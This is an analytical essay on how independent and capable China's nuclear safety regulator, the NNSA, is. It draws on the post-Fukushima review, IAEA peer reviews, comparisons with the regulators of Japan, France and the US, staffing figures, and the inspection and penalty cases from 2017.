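Two months before Fukushima, the State Council Research Office, which advises the cabinet on policy, published a paper on nuclear power in the state-run magazine *Outlook*. According to World Nuclear News' *Maintain nuclear perspective, China told*, the paper recommended making the NNSA an independent regulator directly under the State Council.

The paper also recommended limiting the pace of construction. Energia.gr's *China Should Control Nuclear Power Buildup Pace* (2011), a republished Dow Jones report, put the recommended ceiling at 70 gigawatts of installed capacity by 2020. World Nuclear News gave a figure of around 100, which appears to include reactors still under construction. The Research Office feared that faster growth would run into shortages of equipment, fuel and skilled workers. It also wanted all new plants to use the AP1000, because it thought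 the second-generation designs then popular in China did not protect well enough against severe accidents.

Zhang Guobao, who was about to retire as head of the National Energy Administration, gave a warning similar to the Research Office's in a January 2011 speech. According to that month's TEPIA newsletter, published in Japan, he said the government could not allow blind expansion in which a single province built many nuclear plants. A year earlier he had called the sector overheated and complained that some companies were buying up reactor equipment. Provincial governments wanted plants because they expected them to drive local growth, and the power companies were willing to build them. So the public warnings that China was building too fast came from the cabinet's advisers and the main promoter of nuclear power.

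The government took most of this advice after Fukushima. The plan it adopted in 2012 aimed for 58 gigawatts by 2020, well below the Research Office's ceiling, and required new plants to meet third-generation safety standards. The government did not take the advice about the regulator, even though the 2018 reorganisation was an obvious opportunity to do so. The NNSA remained a name that the environment ministry uses.

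It isn't clear how much the proposal would have achieved. An NNSA directly under the State Council could have taken its case to the premier without going through the environment minister, and it would have had its own budget and a stronger position against other ministries. This would have made it more independent of the companies and the energy officials. But it would still have answered to the cabinet that sets the targets, so it would have been hardly more independent of the leadership.

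### The pause after Fukushima

On 16 March 2011, five days after the tsunami struck Fukushima, the State Council suspended the approval of new nuclear plants, as Industrial Info Resources' *China Suspends Approval of New Nuclear Power Plants* (2011) reported. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chinese Government Divided on Long-Term Future of Nuclear Power* attributes the announcement to the premier, Wen Jiabao. Wen also ordered a safety review of every plant in operation or under construction, but the operating reactors kept running.

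The inspectors started with China's 14 operating reactors, all much newer than those at Fukushima Daiichi, and had finished an initial survey by August 2011, according to *Chinese safety checks* (2011). The whole review took nine months and covered 41 sites, including research reactors, fuel factories and three places where construction was about to begin. The NNSA carried it out with the national earthquake agency and the National Energy Administration, which promotes nuclear power.

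The State Council heard the results in February 2012. The inspectors had concluded that the operating facilities basically met Chinese and IAEA requirements. They also found that one plant's flood defences fell short of new requirements, some research reactors and fuel facilities didn't meet newer earthquake standards, and some plants had no proper procedures for a severe accident. The environment ministry published these findings in mid-2012, roughly when officials had said it would.

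The operator of Qinshan raised its sea wall, and plants around the country bought mobile generators and pumps that could cool a reactor after a total loss of power, equipment the operators at Fukushima had lacked. The NNSA wrote the technical requirements for these improvements. In October 2012, a little over nineteen months after the suspension, the State Council allowed normal construction to resume on the coast but ruled out starting any inland plants before the end of 2015. In practice the pause on new projects lasted longer, since the first approval of entirely new large reactors, at Hongyanhe, came in early 2015.

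The pause was an impressive response for a country with 14 reactors and one of the world's largest construction programmes, and critics who expected the government to press on were wrong. But Wen's cabinet, not the NNSA, ordered the pause within five days, before any inspections, and decided when to end it. The NNSA did much of the technical work in between.

Angela Merkel's government also made a political judgement when it took Germany's oldest reactors offline the same month, so it would be unfair to hold this against China in particular. After an accident that frightens people worldwide, leaders and regulators usually want the same thing. The pause is therefore good evidence that China's leaders will accept a large delay for safety, at least when they are alarmed, but poor evidence of what the NNSA could do if it were alarmed and the leaders weren't.

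### Has the NNSA ever said no?

The NNSA has often ordered companies to fix defects, as its annual reports show. Stronger evidence that it can refuse the builders would be a case where it denied a license for a reactor the government wanted, but there is no well-known example.

The operator of Sanmen 1, the world's first AP1000, had to wait until April 2018 for permission to load fuel, years later than originally scheduled. The wait confirms that the operator needed the NNSA's permission, but it doesn't show that the NNSA was resisting anyone. The project was already very late for engineering reasons, and officials elsewhere in the government also had cause to be careful with the first reactor of its kind.

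Formal refusals are rare everywhere, though. Companies talk to the regulator before they apply, and withdraw or change plans that they expect to fail. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rejected an application from the reactor company Oklo in January 2022, it was news partly because the NRC rarely rejects applications. The lack of a Chinese refusal would be more worrying if the NNSA were known to have approved a bad application, but outsiders can't tell whether it has without access to the applications.

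### Japan and the United States

Japan shows how badly a dependent regulator can fail in a democracy. Its old safety agency was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and in 2012 a parliamentary investigation concluded that the electricity industry had captured the country's regulators. Huang Chun-yuan's *後福島時期核能管制機關的變革方向* (2011), a Taiwanese paper on how regulators should change after Fukushima, reports that an IAEA team that visited Japan in May and June 2011 drew a similar lesson, that regulators must keep their independence and a clear role in all circumstances.

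The Japanese cabinet adopted a policy for reforming its nuclear regulator on 15 August 2011, and an advisory council followed up with a report that December. The new Nuclear Regulation Authority opened in September 2012 under Japan's environment ministry, much as the NNSA sits under China's. In November 2024 the authority refused to let a reactor restart for the first time, because the owner of Tsuruga 2 couldn't rule out an active fault beneath it.

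A regulator can therefore sit within an environment ministry and still refuse. Japan's authority has safeguards that the NNSA lacks. The prime minister appoints its five members for fixed terms with parliament's consent, and the law protects them from dismissal for an unwelcome decision. It also meets in public, so anyone who pressured it would risk being noticed.

Legal protections can weaken too. The NRC was long the model of an independent regulator, with commissioners who serve staggered five-year terms. In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, directing it to set an 18-month deadline for decisions on applications to build and operate new reactors. His stated aim was to quadruple American nuclear capacity by 2050. The following month he dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson, who said he had been given no cause.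 Chinese law sets no time limit on the technical review, so on this one point it now protects the regulator better than the American rules do.

Americans could at least read the order, and Hanson could object to his dismissal in public. If a Chinese leader wanted the NNSA to hurry, he could tell the environment minister in a meeting without anyone outside the government hearing about it.

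## International standards and outside reviews

Chinese citizens can't easily observe the NNSA's work, but foreign regulators have reviewed the agency several times since 2000. They compared it with international standards, and some of their findings are public. As a result, China's safety standards are easier to check than the NNSA's independence.

### How an IAEA standard becomes a Chinese rule

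The IAEA can't order a country to make a reactor safer. Its safety standards bind the agency's own work and the projects it assists, but otherwise each government decides whether to adopt them. The standards have three levels. The top level, the Safety Fundamentals, contains ten general principles. The requirements below it set out what a government, regulator or operator must do, and the guides below those give advice on how to do it.

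IAEA safety standards gain legal force in China when the NNSA writes them into its own regulations, which carry the prefix HAF. In paragraph 10.1 of its 2000 operating requirements, the IAEA told operators to reassess a plant's safety systematically throughout its life, taking account of operating experience and significant new safety information from all relevant sources. Article 10.1 of HAF 103, China's rule on operating a nuclear plant, imposes the same duty in nearly the same words, as quoted by foreign reviewers in the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-Up Report to China* (2016). The design rule, HAF 102, similarly follows the IAEA's design requirements.

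The NNSA adds its own procedures to the borrowed text. When it issues a new rule, operators must check their existing plants against it and submit any modifications for approval. The NNSA can also demand a particular change, as it did when it told every operating plant to modify the screens that, after a leak, keep debris out of the emergency cooling water.

Some parts of the IAEA's standards have no explicit Chinese counterpart. In 2010, foreign reviewers asked China to put all ten of the agency's safety principles into one policy document. In 2016, another team found most of them, at least by implication, in the government's nuclear safety plan. The principle that the operator bears prime responsibility for safety was in a 1986 regulation, and the principle that a radiation risk needs a justification was in a 2002 national standard. The team found no explicit statement of the principle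 that future generations deserve protection, but it decided that Chinese law as a whole reflected the idea and closed the recommendation.

That judgment was generous, because the same team found that China had no comprehensive long-term strategy for radioactive waste, the issue in which future generations have the most at stake. For example, the team asked who would monitor a disposal site after it closed or its operator no longer existed.

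The NNSA also has to repeat the copying whenever the IAEA revises its standards. Its draft plan for 2016 to 2020 listed 179 regulations, rules and guides to write or revise, but it expected to finish and issue only 24 by 2020. It hoped to complete most of the work on another 90 and to start on the remaining 65. In July 2025, reviewers were still advising the NNSA to improve how it aligns its rules with the latest IAEA standards (IAEA, 2025). A plant can therefore comply fully with Chinese rules that are some years behind the international ones.

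Adopting IAEA standards also does little to settle the physicist He Zuoxiu's complaint that China protected its plants less well against earthquakes than Japan did. The IAEA requires countries to assess the earthquakes a site may experience and design for them with a margin, but it lets each country set most of the numbers. Two countries could therefore adopt the same standards and build plants of quite different strength.

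### Why China borrowed other countries' rules

China's first large commercial reactors were imports. According to EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2021*, EDF led the design, construction and commissioning of the two-reactor plant at Daya Bay, which opened in 1994, and then helped CGN build four more reactors at Ling Ao. China also bought reactors from Canada, Russia and the United States.

An imported reactor comes with its home country's engineering codes, which are far more detailed than IAEA standards and specify, for example, how to weld a pressure vessel. The designer's safety calculations assume those codes, so a buyer who replaced them would have to redo much of the work. A young regulator also benefits from importing a design that an experienced regulator elsewhere is reviewing. By 2016 the NNSA was cooperating with its American, French and Russian counterparts on the AP1000,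 the EPR and Russia's VVER. Chinese inspectors exchanged visits with American and French ones to observe inspections at AP1000 and EPR construction sites. The European Union gave two million euros to strengthen the NNSA and its technical centres, and planned to give another three million.

EDF has specialists in Beijing and Shenzhen who promote French codes, since a country that uses French codes is more likely to buy French equipment. In November 2017 AFCEN, the French association that writes those codes, signed an agreement with China's National Energy Administration on mutual recognition of codes and standards. The National Energy Administration plans the expansion of nuclear power, while the NNSA, which regulates safety, was not the signatory. This isn't improper, because industry bodies write engineering codes in many countries, but it means that some of the technical rules behind Chinese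 reactors are partly a matter of trade policy.

Exports gave China another reason to follow rules that foreigners recognise. A foreign customer has its own regulator, which can refuse a Chinese design without embarrassing anyone in its own government. In September 2016 EDF and CGN signed an agreement to develop a British version of the Hualong One, which could not be built without British regulators' approval. Foreign approval is stronger evidence than a visit from reviewers, because the regulator has to decide on a particular design and bear the consequences. But it covers only the version submitted, and it can't show how well Chinese companies build and run the same design at home.

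China may now depend less on foreign rules. Sun (2026) reported in *China's Hualong One 2.0 unveils innovations to boost safety, efficiency* that the new version of the Hualong One reactor uses Chinese standards and is on sale worldwide. Eleven Hualong Ones were in commercial operation in China and abroad in September 2026, and another 36 were under construction or approved. Countries that buy the new version will have to either study Chinese standards closely or trust the NNSA's judgement. The foreign reviewers of 2016 had already urged the NNSA to tell importing countries promptly and frankly about any safety problem with Chinese technology.

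### The Convention on Nuclear Safety

The IAEA's standards are voluntary, but the Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since October 1996, is binding. The UK government's *UK statement to the 10th Review Meeting* (2026) describes it as the key legally binding instrument in the field. Members must license and inspect their plants and keep regulation effectively separate from the promotion of nuclear power. These duties are broad, and the treaty has no inspectors or penalties.

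ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) explains that the convention's members review one another, normally every three years. Each government writes a report on its own nuclear safety, and the others send written questions. The members then meet in Vienna for two weeks to discuss the reports in groups that mix countries with large, small and no nuclear programmes.

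Members seem to take the exchange seriously even though the treaty has no penalties. Before the two-week meeting in April 2026, the 98 members submitted 5,481 written questions and received answers to about 96% of them on time, according to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026). China replied to the questions it received, as did all but three of the other governments. The groups recorded 229 good practices and areas of good performance, and 221 challenges and suggestions. China also gave one of the three presentations in a session on strengthening national regulators.

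Governments have to explain three years later what they did about the criticism. China's report for the sixth review meeting, for instance, has a section responding to the suggestions and challenges from the fifth. This gives the NNSA a useful argument with other ministries, because it can tell them that foreign governments will ask about a problem again.

The review process has weaknesses that favour the country under review. Each group agrees its findings by consensus, and the country under review is a member of the group. Delegates in 2026 also noticed that groups used different methods and reached different kinds of results, so praise from one group may mean less than praise from another. The government also chooses what to put in its report. At the time of the 2026 meeting, the IAEA's website had only 12 national reports, not including China's, though some governments had also published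 theirs on national websites. The IAEA was due to post the rest 90 days after the meeting, except any whose government objected.

### Three visits to the regulator

The most detailed outside evidence on the NNSA comes from the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS), in which the IAEA sends a team of foreign regulators to examine a country's regulator at that country's request. Earlier IAEA teams visited China in 2000 and 2004. The table summarises the three IRRS visits since then.

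| | 2010 | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | Mike Weightman, UK | Ramzi Jammal, Canada | Mark Foy, UK |
| Team | 22 people, 17 of them regulators from 15 countries | 13 people | 24 people, 20 of them regulators from 17 countries |
| Scope | Reactors, fuel plants, radiation sources and waste, but not transport, medical exposure or nuclear security | Progress since 2010, environmental monitoring and the lessons of Fukushima | Full scope, including transport, medical exposure and links with nuclear security |
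| Findings | 39 recommendations and 40 suggestions | 71 of the 79 earlier findings closed, three new recommendations | Number not announced |
| Full report | Public | Public | The government said it planned to publish it |

A recommendation means something falls short of an IAEA requirement, while a suggestion is advice on how to improve. The IAEA warns readers not to compare the totals between countries.

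The 2010 team visited the Qinshan plant, a hospital and a waste site, among other places, and interviewed officials from the agencies that promote nuclear power and managers from the two big nuclear companies. It was impressed by China's commitment to safety and its use of IAEA standards. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to People's Republic of China* (2010) lists priorities for improvement, including new nuclear laws, more money and staff for the regulator, and greater freedom to recruit qualified people. The team also wanted the NNSA to get better at checking companies' safety calculations for itself. This was a significant weakness, since a regulator that can't check the calculations has to trust the applicant.

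By 2016 the government had acted on much of this. The NNSA's staff had roughly tripled, the ministry's budget for nuclear and radiation safety regulation had quadrupled, and the NNSA's technical centre relied less on outside organisations. The second team closed 62 of the 79 findings because China had dealt with them. It closed another nine because it was confident that China would finish the work, and left eight open. It called the NNSA "an effective and credible regulatory body". The 2025 team was more complimentary, apart from its concern about staffing.

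Reviewers were lenient in closing some items in 2016. They closed a suggestion about performance indicators for power reactors, even though their interviews had not confirmed that inspectors were applying detailed procedures. They also closed a recommendation on the operator's responsibility for safety because a draft law covered it. They had seen only the 2013 draft because the latest one was not yet public, and they relied on Chinese assurances that the main principles were still there. Those assurances proved largely correct, as the law adopted in 2017 lists independent regulation among its principles.

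The team was less satisfied on other points. In 2010, reviewers were concerned that the health authorities and the NNSA had overlapping powers over workers' exposure to radiation. The NNSA reported meetings and a new agreement with the health authorities. But when the 2016 team visited an irradiation plant in Beijing, it learned that a third body, the work safety administration, had recently started evaluating the site without coordinating with the NNSA. The team left the findings open.

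### What the reviewers said about independence

Neither the 2010 team nor the 2016 team made a formal finding under the heading of independence. The NNSA is part of a ministry and has no budget of its own, but the IAEA's standard permits such an arrangement. The 2010 team wanted the NNSA to become a "real integrated" authority inside the ministry, under a vice-minister who concentrated mainly on safety regulation. Only six months later, the State Council's own advisers went further and called for an independent regulator directly under the cabinet.

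The review teams noticed signs that the NNSA was not fully independent. The China Atomic Energy Authority, which promotes the industry, led China's dealings with the IAEA in Vienna, so the 2010 team suggested the NNSA have its own line of communication. By 2016 the NNSA had its own staff within the Chinese mission there. The second team thought the arrangement was still "not optimal", but closed the suggestion because it saw no evidence of interference. In 2010 the NNSA was also not China's coordinator for the international system in which countries share reports of plant events, though by 2016 it had gained the right to upload reports.

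The most important advice on independence concerned the two nuclear laws. The 2016 team urged China to write the NNSA's independence into the Nuclear Safety Law, which China adopted the following year. The team also advised that only the Nuclear Safety Law should deal with safety, and that the Atomic Energy Law, which the industry side was drafting, should not conflict with or restrict the NNSA's powers.

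China took the first piece of advice and only part of the second. The Atomic Energy Law does not change reactor licensing, but its Article 38 gives the industry department a share in safety regulation, the kind of overlap the reviewers wanted to avoid. Outside reviews seem to work best when they support something a Chinese agency already wants. The NNSA wrote the first draft of the Nuclear Safety Law in 2013, so the reviewers strengthened its position. They had less effect on the Atomic Energy Law, which rival agencies controlled.

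The IAEA announced in July 2025, six months before the Atomic Energy Law took effect, that China had made impressive progress towards a "capable and independent regulatory body". The endorsement came from a team of 20 experienced regulators. Without the full report, however, outsiders can't tell whether the team studied the draft law, or whether by "independent" it meant independent of the companies, the energy officials or the cabinet.

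### Reviews of plants

Other teams examine the people who run reactors. The IAEA's Operational Safety Review Teams (OSART) compare a plant's practices with IAEA standards. In June 2025, an OSART team spent 17 days at the San'ao plant before it entered commercial operation, again at the Chinese government's request (IAEA, 2025). WANO, whose performance scores Chinese officials often cite, also sends teams of experienced operators to its members' plants.

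These visits get closer to daily work than an IRRS mission does, because reviewers watch staff in the control room and during maintenance. They are also less public. The IAEA normally releases an OSART report after a waiting period unless the government objects. WANO keeps its peer reviews confidential because operators are more candid about their mistakes when they know only other operators will read about them. The reviews may therefore make Chinese plants safer while giving outsiders almost no evidence of it.

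The public may also learn about a review from the organization that was reviewed. In July 2026 an IAEA team completed a follow-up visit on physical protection (guarding nuclear sites and materials against theft and sabotage). Global Times' *IAEA review team recognizes comprehensive improvements in China's nuclear security regime* draws on a release from the China Atomic Energy Authority, which had spent the previous years improving that regime. The article lists improvements and good practices but mentions no remaining weaknesses. The team may have found some, because reviewers nearly always do.

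### Whether good reviews mean good regulation

China took its rules from the IAEA, let foreign reviewers compare its practice with those rules, and fixed most of what the reviewers criticised. Defenders of the NNSA can reasonably argue that a government wanting only the appearance of safety would probably not have invited full teams back in 2016 and 2025, or let the IAEA publish a list of 79 shortcomings.

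I think this shows that China's rules are broadly sound and that its officials take technical criticism seriously, but it doesn't show that the NNSA makes good decisions under pressure. The IAEA (2010) described the first IRRS mission as a peer review and "not an inspection, nor an audit". The government chooses when to invite a team, and the regulator supplies a self-assessment and most of the documents. The team spends about twelve days checking whether the regulator has suitable laws, procedures and staff. It doesn't re-examine whether the NNSA should have licensed a particular reactor. The IAEA's 2025 announcement, for example, doesn't mention the fuel damage at Taishan, the best-known test of the NNSA's judgement since the previous visit.

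Almost every country is reviewed on these terms. France's regulator, ASNR, has been preparing for its own IRRS mission, and it will also be reviewed by invitation, by foreign colleagues who depend heavily on what it shows them. The format is therefore no reason to single out China, but it does make a good review weak evidence in any country.

Japan is the clearest example of what outside reviews can miss. In 2007 an IRRS team judged Japan's old safety agency effectively independent of the energy arm of its ministry, and suggested only that the law could make this clearer. After Fukushima, parliament's investigators concluded that the industry had captured the agency. The reviewers had seen the formal arrangements but missed how people behaved within them.

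After the review team leaves, outsiders can also hold the government to account more easily in France than in China. French legislators, journalists and campaign groups can use a critical IRRS report to press the government, and they have other sources for checking a flattering one. Outsiders in China have fewer other ways to check the regulator, so it matters more there whether the government publishes the report. Lithuania's regulator published its report less than two months after a mission in May 2026, according to VATESI's *Report of the IRRS mission to Lithuania published* (2026). The IAEA expected to deliver China's report in about October 2025, but a year later no public copy is readily available.

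## Staff, inspections and penalties as the fleet grows

The IAEA's 2025 reviewers warned that the NNSA would need many more trained staff. The number depends on how many reactors there are and how far along each one is, because a reactor takes up the regulator's time for years before it produces electricity.

### Counting the reactors

Chinese officials count the fleet in several ways, and the figures can seem to contradict one another. Xinhua reported that the 59 units in commercial operation at the end of 2025 had a capacity of 62.5 gigawatts. But Xinhua's *China's installed nuclear power capacity exceeds 120 mln kilowatts* (2026) reports that the head of the Chinese Nuclear Society put "installed" capacity on the same date at more than 120 gigawatts. He also gave a total of 112 units in operation, under construction or approved. The larger capacity figure only makes sense if it includes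 reactors that were unfinished or not yet started.

An industry yearbook published in April 2026 lists 60 units in commercial operation, 36 under construction and 16 approved but not started, which adds up to the same 112, according to *China's installed nuclear power capacity hits 125M KW, ranks first globally* (2026) by the Azerbaijani news agency Report. By August, 62 units were operating.

That month the NNSA's head, Dong Baotong, said that 65 units had operating licences. His figure is higher because a company needs the licence before it loads fuel, and a new unit then goes through months of tests. At Fuqing 4 in 2017, the NNSA approved fuel loading on 9 June, loading began four days later, and the unit was ready for commercial operation on 17 September. The counts of 62 and 65 are consistent if three units were loading fuel or being tested.

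Dong's forecast of nearly 100 licensed units by 2030 means about eight new licences a year. China can reach that total without approving more reactors, since 36 units were already under construction in April.

### Approvals since 2019

The State Council approved no new commercial reactors from 2016 to 2018 but has approved some every year since. The totals below for 2019 to 2025 are the ones the trade press usually gives.

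| Year | Reactors approved |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 6 (some counts give 4, leaving out two demonstration units in Shandong) |
| 2020 | 4 |
| 2021 | 5 |
| 2022 | 10 |
| 2023 | 10 |
| 2024 | 11 |
| 2025 | 10 |
| 2026, to August | 8 |

China approved 56 reactors from 2019 to 2025, and 53 reactors were still under construction or waiting to start at the end of 2025. Nearly all of the 56 have therefore yet to go through final licensing and start-up tests, which the NNSA has to supervise closely. The reactors approved in 2025 included two more units at Taishan.

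The eight approvals of 2026 appeared in company filings dated 31 July. Power Magazine's *Chinese Government Approves Eight New Nuclear Units as Major Reactor Buildout Continues* (2026) lists the sites as Taipingling in Guangdong, Zhuanghe in Liaoning, Jinqimen in Zhejiang and Laiyang in Shandong, and puts the investment at more than 170 billion yuan ($25 billion). The magazine, citing Chinese media, described all eight as Hualong Ones, but China Daily counted six. A second design would give the regulator another set of safety calculations to check. Some of the eight are also demonstration units for the new version of the Hualong One, which will need fresh review too.

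China will probably have to approve reactors faster. Power Magazine reported a target of 200 gigawatts by 2035. The 120 reactors now operating, under construction or approved amount to about 135 gigawatts, so China would need almost 60 more. Construction takes about five years, so the State Council would have to approve them by about 2030, or around 14 a year.

China's industry can build up to 50 units at once, according to the yearbook. Whether the NNSA could properly supervise 50 construction sites depends mostly on its staff.

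### How many people the NNSA has

After the expansion that IAEA reviewers noted in 2016, the NNSA's headquarters departments, regional offices and technical centre had roughly 1,000 staff in total, with the largest share at the technical centre. That figure is about ten years old, and a current official total is hard to find. The NNSA's spending is even harder to determine because it has no budget separate from the ministry's. The 2025 IAEA team praised the government for providing people and money, but its announcement gave no amounts.

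By the end of 2017, 429 people had completed the NNSA's introductory training course and 282 had completed the intermediate one, according to its annual report for that year (国家核安全局, 2019). These figures give some idea of how new the workforce was. A regulator that grows this quickly has many inspectors who have seen only a few refuellings.

It also recruits from a small pool. In 2017, 2,264 people registered for China's national examination for nuclear safety engineers, 1,310 sat it and 91 passed, a pass rate of 7%. Nuclear companies want the same people. That year the NNSA also ran a campaign against engineers who lent their certificates to companies they didn't really work for, which suggests that some firms found it easier to borrow a certificate than to hire a qualified engineer.

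### Staff per reactor

The table compares China's rough figure with rounded totals for France's ASNR and the American NRC.

| Country | Staff | Power reactors | Staff per reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | About 1,000 in the mid-2010s | 65 with operating licences | 15 |
| France | About 2,000 after the merger of 2025 | 57 | 35 |
| United States | About 2,800 in 2024 | 94 | 30 |

On these figures, China has about half as many regulators per reactor as the United States. But in 2016, when the IAEA counted 32 operating units in China, the same 1,000 people came to 31 per reactor, about the American level, so the regulator was reasonably well staffed for its fleet at the time. The NNSA has probably grown since, so the real ratio today is likely to be higher than 15 per reactor. To match the American ratio, it would need about 1,950 people for 65 reactors and about 3,000 for 100.

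In one respect, the comparison makes China's staffing look better than it is, because it leaves out reactors under construction. The United States and France are building few or none. China had 36 under construction in April, and dividing its 1,000 regulators among those and the 60 in operation would give about ten per reactor.

In other respects the comparison is unfair to China. The French total includes researchers and people who oversee radiation in hospitals. Most American plants are decades old and differ in design, whereas a Chinese inspector can apply much of what they learn at one Hualong One reactor to the next. Provincial governments in China also supervise many users of radioactive materials, so the central staff don't have to.

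The NNSA's staff don't spend all their time on reactors either. In 2017 a national campaign on radioactive sources covered 10,750 companies. The ministry also regulated electromagnetic fields under the NNSA's name, so the same annual report covers high-voltage power lines and mobile phone masts. Officials dealt with 28 disputes over electromagnetic fields that year, including four lawsuits.

A headcount also doesn't show where inspectors work. The NRC posts resident inspectors at every operating plant, normally at least two per site, and moves them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the operator. China's 2017 Nuclear Safety Law requires the NNSA to send inspectors to sites under construction, in operation or being dismantled, but sets no number per site.

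France decided against resident inspectors because its regulator, ASN, thought inspectors should work in a group large enough to share experience and should see different companies' plants. ASN had 332 inspectors at the end of 2024, some covering several fields, and each regional inspector joined at least one inspection in another region every year (ASN). That comes to about six inspectors per reactor, although many also inspected other things. France's example shows that a regulator can work well without resident inspectors if it has enough inspectors to visit often.

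### The two new departments

The ministry's new departments for construction and operation became publicly known in October 2026, when Chinese media noticed jobs in them among the listings for the 2027 civil service examination. Global Times also found the operation department on the ministry's website.

A reporter for the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 concluded that the ministry had probably just split up and rearranged what it already had (*加強核能安全監管 大陸生態環境部新設2個核安司*). The old departments were still on the ministry's website, and the advertised duties were almost identical to those of the existing nuclear power department.

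Neither outlet gave the size of the new departments. Ministry departments in China usually have a few dozen people at most, so even two entirely new ones would add only dozens of staff. Most inspection and technical review happens in the regional offices and the technical centre, so new posts there would do more to raise the ratio.

Separate departments for construction and operation could still be useful. With eight or ten projects approved every year, managers who handle both will be tempted to give most of their attention to the projects that need a licence next. A split makes that less likely, but knowledge could get lost when a reactor passes from one department to the other. At Hongyanhe, for example, a builder's mistake buckled a cooling-water tank, which could have caused an emergency once the plant was operating.

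The NNSA is also trying to get more out of the staff it has. The 2025 IAEA team listed the NNSA's AI-based tools for decision-making, oversight and managing knowledge as a good practice. Such tools can search old licensing files much faster than a person, but someone still has to inspect the plant's equipment in person.

### What the inspectors do

The 2017 annual report gives the dates of individual inspections, so it shows how the regulator works in practice. China then had 37 units in commercial operation and 19 under construction.

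Many of the inspections took place just before a restart. A pressurised water reactor has to shut down for refuelling every year or so, and in China the operator can't restart the chain reaction until the NNSA has inspected the plant and lifted what it calls a control point. Each day of waiting is expensive, because a Hualong One generates nearly 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or about 27 million a day. The NNSA can therefore put pressure on an operator without imposing a penalty.

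For 15 restarts at eight plants in 2017, the report gives both the date the inspection began and the date of the approval.

| | Days from start of inspection to approval |
|---|---|
| Shortest (Tianwan 1) | 0 |
| Median | 5 |
| Longest (Fangjiashan 1) | 13 |

Quick approvals aren't necessarily careless, since inspectors from the regional office can follow the work while the reactor is shut down, and a well-prepared operator should pass. The longest wait also included a national holiday. But an inspection that ends in approval within a week mainly checks that the operator has met the conditions for restarting, and is unlikely to uncover a problem nobody thought to look for.

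At Fangjiashan, for example, staff have to test the seal on the containment's large hatch for heavy equipment every time they close it. In November 2017, after learning of another plant's experience, the operator searched its records and found eight closures without a test. The event dated from October 2015. The NNSA blamed poor management and rated the event level 0.

The industry's system for sharing lessons worked here, and the operator reported its own mistake. But if the NNSA inspected the earlier restarts as it did those in 2017, its inspectors also missed the omission.

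Zhang's *China Has Effective Nuclear Safety System, Ministry Says* reports the ministry's claim that it controls quality at every stage, including manufacturing. In 2017, 193 Chinese companies held licences to design, make, install or test safety equipment. The NNSA carried out 52 general inspections and 32 special ones that year. At that rate, a company could expect a general inspection about once every four years. Ten of the special inspections examined safety culture, meaning whether managers and workers put safety first even when it is inconvenient.

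The NNSA also checks imported equipment. In 2017 it sent back 60 of the 478 batches that importers submitted, or about one in eight. The report doesn't explain whether the equipment or the paperwork was at fault. Even so, this is better evidence that the NNSA can refuse approval than anything in its reactor licensing, though turning down imported parts is much easier than turning down a reactor that the cabinet has approved.

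### Who gets punished

Three cases from 2017 show the NNSA dealing with a plant's staff, a manufacturer and one of the two big nuclear groups.

The first involved the control room at Ningde, a four-unit plant on the coast of Fujian. The NNSA revoked a shift supervisor's senior operator licence, so the supervisor could no longer run a reactor, and gave another operator a formal warning. The NNSA's account gives the punishments but not the offence.

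Ningde also reported seven of the country's 40 operating events that year, all level 0, and the NNSA attributed four of the seven to human error. A radiation monitor inside the containment of unit 4 was out of action for a long time. Staff at the other three units hadn't done required checks on valves in a system that monitors the air inside the containment. The Daya Bay and Ling Ao plants, also run by CGN and with six reactors between them, reported no events. The NNSA may have been punishing conduct in one of the Ningde events or something unrelated.

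The regulator also looked at how other plants managed their operators. At Hongyanhe that November, inspectors examined the training programme, how the plant recorded and handled operating events, and its arrangements for operators' mental health.

In the second case, the NNSA told Harbin Electric (Qinhuangdao), a heavy equipment manufacturer, to stop examining welders for three months. Welders who work on nuclear safety equipment need a certificate, and the NNSA leaves the examinations to 15 approved centres, some at companies that employ welders. The centres ran 211 rounds of practical tests in 2017, and the NNSA made 36 on-the-spot checks and eight general inspections of the centres. A lax centre could put unqualified welders to work on many reactors before anyone noticed, so stopping the examinations was sensible.

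The NNSA treated CNNC more gently. On 4 July 2017 one of its deputy heads summoned the company to a meeting about its use of noncompliant containers to transport uranium hexafluoride, a corrosive compound used in making fuel, and about radioactive waste that was ready for disposal but hadn't left its site. The two sides agreed on measures to make the containers comply and a plan for shipping the waste. Chinese regulators often use such meetings as a step short of a penalty. This one may well have fixed the problem faster than a fine would have, but the regulator was negotiating with a company that had broken the rules.

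The NNSA also took action against 12 of the 193 equipment companies for violations in 2017, but didn't name them in its summary of the year. Two approval notices suggest that it can stop a supplier's work. In March it renewed the manufacturing licence of China Nuclear Industry 23 Construction, a state-owned company that installs equipment in reactors, and allowed the company to resume manufacturing. In July it did the same for a pump maker in Dalian. Both companies must have stopped for a time, although the titles of the notices don't give the reason.

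### What the penalties show

The number of published penalties depends on how often companies break the rules, how often inspectors notice, and how often the regulator punishes them and publishes the result. A low number could mean that companies follow the rules or that inspectors miss many violations. An increase could mean that companies are breaking the rules more often or that inspections have improved.

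The lack of large published fines in China is only weak evidence against the NNSA, because even in the United States fines are too small to deter a utility by themselves. The NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* lists 73 escalated enforcement actions in 2024, the category for more serious violations. Only 14 came with proposed fines, which totalled $188,000. A large reactor earns that in a little over four hours at an electricity price of $40 per megawatt-hour. Utilities are hurt more by the publicity, the extra inspections and above all the threat of a shutdown.

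The 2017 cases are evidence of both a working inspectorate and a weak safety culture. The NNSA ended a shift supervisor's career in the control room, sent back imported equipment and suspended welding examinations. But the cases also include skipped containment tests at one plant, skipped valve checks at another, and engineers who rented out their names. These lapses in routine work are more worrying than a broken pump because they suggest that people had got used to not following the rules.

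Critics can fairly point out that the penalties in the NNSA's summary of the year fell on individual operators and equipment suppliers, not on the companies that own the reactors. In a special safety campaign in 2017, the ministry inspected 13 nuclear power bases together with the state planning commission, the National Energy Administration and the agency for defence industry. Their presence probably made the companies take the campaign more seriously, but it also meant that agencies that promote nuclear power helped to judge its safety.

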